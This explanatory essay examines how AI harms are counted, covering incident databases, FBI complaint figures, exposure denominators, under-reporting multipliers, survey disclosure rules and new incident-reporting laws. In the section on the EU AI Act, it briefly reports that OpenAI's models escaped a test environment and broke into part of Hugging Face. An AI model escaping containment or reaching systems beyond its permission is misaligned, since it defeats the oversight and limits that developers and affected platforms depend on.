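A record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) starts when someone submits a published source, usually a news article. A human editor then applies the test in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The source must describe a specific event in which someone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to transfer money and a bank employee stops the transfer, that counts as a near harm. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody acted on usually doesn't count.

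Editors of incident databases add later articles and lawsuits about an event to its existing record. But they may keep one record for a whole campaign and separate records for events within it, so a simple total can count some events twice. They record public allegations without ruling on whether every claim is true.

The AIID depends on a small group of volunteers for its records. Isaak Mengesha and colleagues report in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* that it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. If the most active ones stopped submitting, the count would probably fall even if AI-enabled harms were just as common.

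The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard that could lead to one, or neither. The monitor groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so it may count a story as a second incident if it returns to the news a month later, when the victim sues. It also includes some general warnings and trend stories, such as the Hiya survey. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID.

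The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its records from the AIID and uses language models to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity, among other things. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts separately rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model matched the experts' joint verdict at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but this is a low standard for severity because the experts agreed so little. A chart of "severe" AI incidents therefore depends on judgements that experts often disagree about.

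### The FBI's complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints, usually filed by victims. Analysts review them "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime and an adjusted loss. The center first tracked AI in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, or 2.2% of all complaints, with reported losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. Some people file more than once, so the number of complaints is not the number of people who filed.

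A complaint gets the AI label if it mentions AI. Someone who never suspected that a voice was cloned will not mention AI, so the label misses some real cases. It also gets applied to some scams that did not use AI. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026) describes investment scams in which criminals claim that an AI will trade cryptocurrency on the victim's behalf. A complaint about a fake "AI trading bot" gets the label even if the criminals used no AI. This could matter a great deal, because investment scams account for $632 million of the $893 million.

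Reported losses from investment scams totalled $8.6 billion. The FBI concludes from the gap between the two figures that many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved. But the gap would be the same if most of those scams involved no AI.

The average loss is about $40,000 in complaints that mention AI, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. This is mostly because investment complaints, which have much larger losses, are a larger share of the complaints that mention AI. Among investment complaints, the average is $145,000 for those that mention AI and $118,500 overall. Among all other complaints, the averages are $14,500 and $13,100, respectively. So the overall gap is poor evidence that AI makes a given scam much more costly.

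The tables are also hard to reconcile. The label is available only after someone has chosen a crime type, yet the counts for the crime types listed for AI complaints add up to 13,496, about 60% of the total. One table lists 7,623 complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, and another lists 8,712.

### Why a count can rise while harm per use falls

A count of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

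$$\text{count} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per exposure} \times \text{share reported}$$

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That is a rise of 55%. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the share reported stayed the same, harm per use must have fallen by 22%:

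$$\frac{\text{harm per use in 2025}}{\text{harm per use in 2024}} = \frac{362/233}{2} = 0.78$$

Other assumptions give very different answers from the same two totals.

| Change in use | Change in share reported | Implied change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | +55% |
| Up 20% | None | +29% |
| Doubled | None | −22% |
| Doubled | Up by half | −48% |
| Doubled | Halved | +55% |

A doubling of use is plausible for chatbots. ChatGPT went from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. But chatbot use doesn't measure exposure to wrongful arrests through facial recognition or crashes of automated cars. The yearly incident total includes all of these harms, so no single denominator would suit it.

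The share of harms reported can change just as easily. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases got through each stage, 1.6% would reach the database. Raising that share from 50% to 54% at every stage would increase the count by 59% with no change in the number of harms, which is slightly more than the whole rise from 2024 to 2025.

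The AIID's totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index both give 233 incidents for 2024, so the newer edition may have reused the older figure. If it did, the comparison between years is probably fairer, because incidents from each year had a similar length of time to be added.

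Incident counts depend heavily on how the incidents are collected. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, according to AI News, while the AIID averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Because the two databases collect incidents differently, this gap doesn't show that AI became 14 times as dangerous.

### Comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate more harm from more use. The analyst first writes a monitoring question in a fixed form: among these subjects who have this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happen in this period? The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in each of two periods, using the strongest evidence available:

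1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports
2. a combination of partial sources
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate at all, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree

Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. The question then falls into one of four groups, depending on the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure, unless those trends are too uncertain to classify.

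| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The main example is about conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The aim is to estimate how many times a year the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them.

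Estimates from the databases were very unstable. A language model searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found two matching records for 2024, representing two harms. For 2025 it found 12, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the 12 described individual people, three described safety tests, and three summarised many cases at once. Nearly all of the increase came from two of these summaries: an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI record described only users in distress, not harmful answers.

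The search of the OECD's monitor found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024, with one person harmed, and three for 2025, with four people harmed.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their main estimates from other sources:

- They estimated that weekly US chatbot users rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
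- They multiplied these by 0.15%, the share of ChatGPT users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, according to OpenAI. That gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
- They multiplied again by the share of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard. They put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

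This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the chatbot's failure rate in these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

The classification is "Mitigating", with medium confidence. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave this result 58.6% of the time, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. These percentages depend on the researchers' rough guesses about the size of the errors, so the decimal places mean little.

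The label is easy to misread because harmful conversations increased by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues say readers should always look at the absolute numbers alongside it. They also point out that their estimate treats teenagers like adults and all chatbots like ChatGPT, although many of the best-known suicides involved teenagers, and companion services are designed to agree with their users.

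Another weakness is that the estimate depends almost entirely on one company's data. OpenAI measured the 0.15% once, in October 2025, and the calculation applies it to every week of both years, so the estimated growth in exposure is just the growth in users. The estimated fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's evaluation of its own models, which used especially challenging conversations. If other companies' chatbots did not improve as much, the fall was smaller. The incident databases showed that such cases occur but contributed almost nothing else to the result.

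### Fields with and without a denominator

The framework works better for automated vehicles. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes that occur while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. Companies filed 537 reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 90%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. By that estimate, reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

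*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls automated driving the one AI field where the denominator problem largely does not exist. That is a little overstated, because the mileage is also an estimate. The 2025 figure relies on milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, announced on social media, and on a guess at Waymo's share of all automated miles. One source implied a share of 49% and another 68%, and the estimate uses their average. The lower share would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher share about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate of 9.4, so the conclusion that the rate fell holds with either share.

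Most of these reports concern property damage, and several can describe the same crash, so even a good rate has limits. It also can't show whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers without comparable figures for people driving on the same kinds of roads.

For deepfakes, even the choice of denominator is unclear. Santoro lists several possibilities, including the number of synthetic files produced, the number of people exposed to them and the number of situations in which one could do damage. Nobody keeps a register of any of these. Rates based on different denominators could also move in opposite directions. If the number of fake videos rose tenfold, the number of viewers doubled and the number of fraud cases tripled, fraud would have fallen per video and risen per viewer.

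Rates of AI-enabled fraud are harder to estimate because criminals don't publish how many calls they place, and failed attempts rarely reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues judged deepfake scams unclassifiable. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a general population as the exposure, although the number of people criminals targeted would be far more informative.

Hiring software is known to be widespread, but how much employers use it is unclear. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. A denominator based on companies can therefore hardly grow, even if the software screens twice as many applicants next year. The useful denominator is the number of hiring decisions that AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose and no regulator collects.

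### Multiplying to correct for under-reporting

Some organisations try to work out true losses from reported losses by estimating the share reported. The Consumer Federation of America used this method to estimate that online scams cost Americans 7 to 25 times what they report. Winters, who works there, gave the estimate to the Senate in July 2026.

The lower multiplier comes from a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, in which 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to the police (1 ÷ 0.14 = 7.1). The upper multiplier comes from studies in which 4% to 5% of cases were reported. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) describes the 14% as a conservative choice but cites surveys with higher reporting rates. The table applies five of the rates cited in that report to the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI for 2025.

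| Source of the rate | Reported to | Share reported | Multiplier | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPX1031, a financial services company | Any relevant authority | 43% | 2.3 | $49 billion |
| Pew Research Center | Police | 26% | 3.8 | $80 billion |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics | Police | 14% | 7.1 | $148 billion |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | Police | About 10% | 10 | $209 billion |
| Federal Trade Commission research | Government agencies | 2.6% | 38 | $803 billion |

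The rates differ partly because the surveys asked about different kinds of fraud and different authorities. None of them measured reporting to the FBI's complaint center. The 2017 survey counts victims who tell only the local police as having reported, but they may never appear in the FBI's data, which would make the right multiplier larger. The survey also covered individuals, while the FBI's total includes about $3 billion in losses from business email fraud, and companies may report more or less often than individuals.

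The most doubtful step is using the share of victims who report to scale up reported losses. Suppose 900 people lose $500 each and 10% of them report it, while 100 people lose $50,000 each and half report it. Then 140 of the 1,000 victims report, or 14%, which implies a multiplier of 7.1. Reported losses are about $2.5 million, so that multiplier would give an estimate of $18 million. True losses are about $5.5 million, so the right multiplier is 2.1. The Consumer Federation acknowledges that victims may be more likely to report large losses but defends the assumption.

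Surveys of victims also miss people who don't yet realize they are being scammed. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded, according to PPC Land. Leaving such people out lowers survey estimates of losses by an unknown amount.

A fixed multiplier also adds nothing to a comparison between years. Reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, so the Consumer Federation's estimate of true losses rose by 26% as well. If the share of losses reported had grown from 14% to 16%, true losses would have risen by only 10%.

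The multiplier is weakest for AI. In its July update, the Consumer Federation of America multiplied the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. The federation wrote in its press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the total already included that amount, because the FBI's AI label applies to complaints counted in it.

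An estimate of AI-enabled losses also needs to account for how many victims recognise that AI was used. If only a third of reported losses from AI-enabled fraud carry the AI label, the $6.3 billion becomes $19 billion. If half of the labelled losses involve fake "AI" products and no actual AI, it becomes $3.2 billion. Nobody has measured either share.

### Questions that counts can answer

A single well-documented record can prove that a harm occurs, just as a victim's account can. Since the AI Incident Database (AIID) records allegations, a careful reader would check the court filings, official investigations or company statements it links to.

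A count can also give a lower bound once an analyst has removed duplicates, general stories and events that don't fit the definition. After this filtering, the OECD's 77 matches for 2025 supported a claim of "at least four people", provided that the reports are true. To get a lower bound from the FBI's 22,364 complaints, someone would have to read them and remove repeat filings and cases where AI was only a sales pitch.

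A lack of records is stronger evidence that a harm is rare for some harms than for others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to pick up events that are dramatic, clearly linked to AI and reported in English, such as a fatal crash of an automated car. If no such crash appears for a year in a country with a free press, there were probably few or none. But a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear. Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and company data instead for harms that are very common or very private.

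Incident databases and complaints are most useful for finding harms that nobody has thought to ask about. FBI complaints describe online job interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. The aim is apparently to get inside a company's computer network. Victims reported losing almost $13 million to employment scams involving AI, about 1.4% of all reported AI-related losses, so anyone looking only at the money might overlook these scams. But a survey designer could use the complaints to ask a random sample of employers whether anyone they interviewed online in the past year turned out to be using a false voice or face.

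## How to report figures on AI harm

Readers can judge a figure on AI harm only if its publisher explains how it was produced. Pollsters have detailed rules on what to disclose, and the people who run incident databases warn users against misreading the counts. New laws in Europe and the United States will require some AI companies to report incidents to governments, though the public will see little of what they report.

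### Rules for surveys

The most detailed rules are in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) from AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, whose members amended it in June. Researchers who release a result must name the sponsor and the firm that did the work, and give the exact question wording, the population, the recruitment method, any payment to respondents, the dates, the number of interviews, the weighting method and the checks for bad data. They must also say if they did not weight the answers or check their quality.

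Other important facts are available only on request, within 30 days. These include the records needed to calculate a participation rate, details of how the panel recruits and keeps its members, and the number of respondents behind each subgroup estimate.

Hiya's press release on deepfake calls would not meet this standard, since it left out the recruitment method, the weighting and the question wording. But the Code binds only AAPOR's members, who also promise to make a good-faith effort to correct clients who misrepresent their data. If a firm asks people whether they believe they have received a deepfake call, and the client writes a headline saying that such calls "hit" them, the firm should correct the headline publicly, although the Code allows for honest disagreement about interpretation.

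AAPOR once called it "misleading" to report a margin of error for an opt-in sample (quoted in Langer, 2026). Since 2015, it has allowed such measures of precision if the publisher describes the model behind them and explains how it validated the model's assumptions. Otherwise, the publisher must state that the sample was not random, that the publisher is giving no measure of precision, and how this may affect the conclusions.

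AAPOR's 2016 guidance suggests that publishers who give a margin state that it assumes the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased, and then either cite a study that tested this assumption or say that they did not test it. AAPOR noted that such tests were rare for both random and opt-in samples. A margin such as Common Sense Media's ±2.7 points would therefore usually need a sentence saying that it depends on an untested assumption.

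Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that polls instead report a total margin of error, which includes bias. It comes from the mean squared error:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{sampling variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

The bias is unknown, so the total margin is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error. Suppose 6% of 1,000 volunteers report a harm and all of them answer truthfully. The standard error is 0.75 percentage points. If the participation ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5, the true prevalence could be anywhere from 1.3% to 11.3%, so the bias could be as large as 5.3 points. The total margin is then √(0.75² + 5.3²), or about 5.4 points. With 10,000 volunteers it would be almost the same, at 5.3 points.

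A single plus-or-minus figure works badly for a rare harm, because the true value can be much further above the estimate than below it. A publisher could instead apply the two extreme participation ratios to the ends of the sampling interval. For 1,000 volunteers, the sampling interval is 4.5% to 7.5%, and applying the ratios widens it to about 0.9% to 14%.

### Warnings attached to counts

In their October 2026 guide to the AI Incident Database (AIID), Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to avoid presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and explain what the database tends to miss. Suppose one company has 500 million users and 50 recorded incidents, and another has 20 million users and 10 incidents. The second company has a fifth as many incidents but five times as many per user. Even the per-user comparison would be unfair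 if journalists watched one company more closely.

A company's count can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. Editors sometimes merge two entries for the same company, which can suddenly raise its total. Researchers should therefore record the date they accessed the data. Products change too, so a total for one chatbot since 2022 combines incidents from very different systems sold under the same name.

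Older reporting systems carry similar warnings. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System lets anyone report a health problem that followed a vaccination. The agencies running it warn that a report does not show that the vaccine caused the problem, and that the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA warns that these reports are voluntary and can't show how common a problem is, but it treats the number of reported events as a minimum for the true number.

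The vaccine count is not a minimum for injuries that vaccines cause, because a fever after a vaccination might have happened anyway. The FBI's count of complaints that mention AI is not a minimum for AI-enabled harm unless it excludes cases in which AI was only a sales pitch.

A count becomes much more useful once someone has measured what share of events it captures. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of incident reporting in nine American industries, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration, so 1,000 reports imply about 1,100 collisions. The reports come through many separate channels, so one can catch what another misses. For online fraud, by contrast, estimates of the share that victims report range from 2.6% to 43%.

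### What the new laws will publish

| Rules | Who reports | Start | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | August 2026, but most duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | No duty to publish reports |
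| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state | January 2026 | An annual summary from 2027, without individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state | 2027 | No duty to publish reports |
| OECD common reporting framework | Nobody is obliged to | Already available | Depends on who adopts it |

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act seems to apply already, although companies may have little to report until the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk take effect. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed the high-risk rules but did not list Article 73 among the provisions it delayed.

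High-risk systems already on the market when those rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As new systems replace exempt ones, more incidents will become reportable, so the number of reports would rise even if every system were as safe as before.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the reporting duty several aims, including warning authorities early and holding providers accountable. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people report less freely when they fear punishment. The number of reports may therefore depend partly on how strictly authorities treat the companies that file them.

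Article 55 of the EU AI Act has already led to at least one disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident, but they argue that future incidents may not be reportable. The public knows about this incident because OpenAI and outside investigators also wrote about it.

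The American laws cover few companies and mostly very severe events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that SB 53's thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the RAISE Act as similarly narrow and finds no requirement in either law to disclose reports publicly. SB 53 does require California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised annual summary, but with so few companies and such high thresholds, it may contain hardly any incidents. It will not show how common cloned-voice scams or sexual deepfakes are.

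The OECD's framework is a shared template for describing an incident, which would make reports from different countries easier to compare. The European Commission says it wants its rules to align with the framework. But a better description of each incident does not show how many incidents went unreported.

None of these regimes appears to require companies to report how many people used a system or how often. Some companies will have such figures, because the AI Act also makes them monitor their products after release. The EU already demands something similar from banks. Gomez and colleagues point out that, under its rules on digital resilience in finance, one test of whether a computer failure is serious is whether it affected more than 10% of users. A bank can't apply that test without knowing how many users it has. AI companies could likewise report their number of users with each incident.

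### What every published figure should state

AAPOR's rules cover much of what a reader needs to know about a survey of AI harm, but not all of it.

| What to state | Does AAPOR require it? |
|---|---|
| Who is in the sample and how the researchers found them | Yes, at release |
| The response or completion rate, and what it is a percentage of | Only the records needed to calculate it, on request |
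| The exact wording of the question, and which respondents saw it | Wording at release |
| The period the question covers, as well as the dates of the survey | Survey dates at release; the period only if the wording includes it |
| The unit, such as people, accounts, households, conversations or events | Not as a separate item |
| How anyone established that AI was involved | No |
| How the researchers screened out bogus respondents, and how many they removed | Methods at release |
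| The weighting variables and the source of the population totals | Yes, at release |
| A range that includes bias as well as sampling error | No |

The evidence that AI was involved matters most for AI-enabled harms. It may be a respondent's impression of a voice, a classifier's output, a forensic test or a criminal's confession, and some of these are far more reliable than others. A report of a survey that records impressions should use a verb such as "believed" in both its headline and its methods section.

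A company reporting figures from its own data should publish its classifier's definition of the harm, which takes the place of a survey's question wording. It should also publish the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the number of conversations examined, whether it corrected the result for the classifier's errors, and whether it counted users, conversations or messages.

Incident counts need four further items:

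- **Inclusion rule:** what qualifies as an incident, and whether near misses, safety tests and general warnings count.
- **Duplicates:** how the analyst treated several articles about one event, or several complaints from one person.
- **Access date:** when the analyst downloaded or searched the data.
- **Exposure:** the best available number of users, uses or miles, or a plain statement that nobody knows it.

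### Three headlines rewritten

| Published headline | Sentence that the data support |
|---|---|
| Common Sense Media: nearly half of teens have seen sexual material made with AI, and "almost a quarter" have seen such material showing themselves or people they know | In an online survey of 1,314 American teenagers from opt-in panels, 44% said they had seen sexual content that they believed was AI-generated, and about 11% said they had seen it depicting themselves or someone they knew. |
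| The *Guardian*: "More than a million people every week show suicidal intent" | OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, but did not publish the estimate's error rate. |
| Consumer Federation of America: "Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes" | In 2025, people reported losing $20.9 billion in complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, including $893 million in complaints that mention AI. |

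The first rewritten sentence gives the share of everyone surveyed and makes clear that the teenagers judged for themselves whether the content came from AI.

The *Guardian*'s figure of a million depends on a separate user count, so the percentage is safer to lead with. "Every week" also suggests repeated measurement, but OpenAI published a single estimate. Specialists make mistakes with these figures too. Gomez and colleagues write that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but OpenAI's 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania.

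The Consumer Federation's $148 billion estimate depends on its choice of multiplier for unreported losses. A journalist can avoid choosing a multiplier and still mention that many victims don't report their losses. A journalist can likewise cite Stanford's AI Index to write that "The AIID recorded 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024", but the index doesn't support the claim that AI became 55% more dangerous.

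Accurate headlines can still be short. "One in nine teens in online survey report seeing sexual AI content of themselves or people they know" would fit on most news sites.

### Acting without a prevalence figure

Campaigners can reasonably object that these caveats delay action on harms that are real but unmeasured. A debate about participation ratios does not help a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude image of her. Good surveys take time and money, and victims of the worst abuse may be the least likely to answer them. Demands for better data can also favour the companies responsible, because a company that keeps its usage figures secret can dismiss every estimate of harm for lacking a denominator.

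But officials can often act on a lower bound, which requires no claim about the whole population. A rule is worthwhile if the harm already confirmed is large enough:

$$\text{confirmed losses} \times \text{share prevented} > \text{annual cost of the rule}$$

Suppose investigators reviewed the FBI's complaints and confirmed that criminals had used AI in cases accounting for half of the $893 million in losses. A rule that prevented a tenth of those confirmed losses would save about $45 million a year. If the rule cost $20 million a year, it would be worthwhile even if there were no other victims. An advocate could then report losses of "at least $446 million a year", which is harder to dispute than a much larger figure from an opt-in survey.

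Confirmed losses are a lower bound, so they can be enough to justify a rule but can't count against one. If the rule cost $200 million a year, confirmed losses alone would not justify it, but unreported losses might. Officials would then need an estimate of total losses, with a range that accounts for bias.

The EU recently acted on sexual deepfakes without a prevalence figure. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned the sale of AI systems intended to create realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. In the preamble, the legislators justify the ban by the severity of the harm and the "widespread use" of these tools, but don't estimate the number of victims.

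Evidence of scale can help show urgency even when it doesn't measure prevalence. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak, which is enough to justify immediate action. But it would be a mistake to multiply that peak rate by the hours in a year and report an annual total of 59 million images.

Exaggeration can also delay action. If a campaign relies on one inflated figure and has to withdraw it, opponents can use the retraction to dismiss the harm itself. An inflated starting figure also makes a law harder to evaluate. If the first survey includes many false answers and the next screens them out, the harm will seem to have fallen even if the law did nothing.

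The objection is strongest for harms that leave few records. Fraud appears on bank statements, but a person's growing dependence on a chatbot may never lead to an event that anyone reports, so a government that acted only on confirmed cases would neglect it. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance, where firms set a tolerance for fraud losses and respond when losses exceed it. AI companies could track the share of users who show signs of distress, and regulators could step in when it changes abnormally.

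This could work even if the true prevalence were unknown, as long as each company kept its definition and classifier the same. To compare companies, regulators would also need shared categories, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not used in their published figures.
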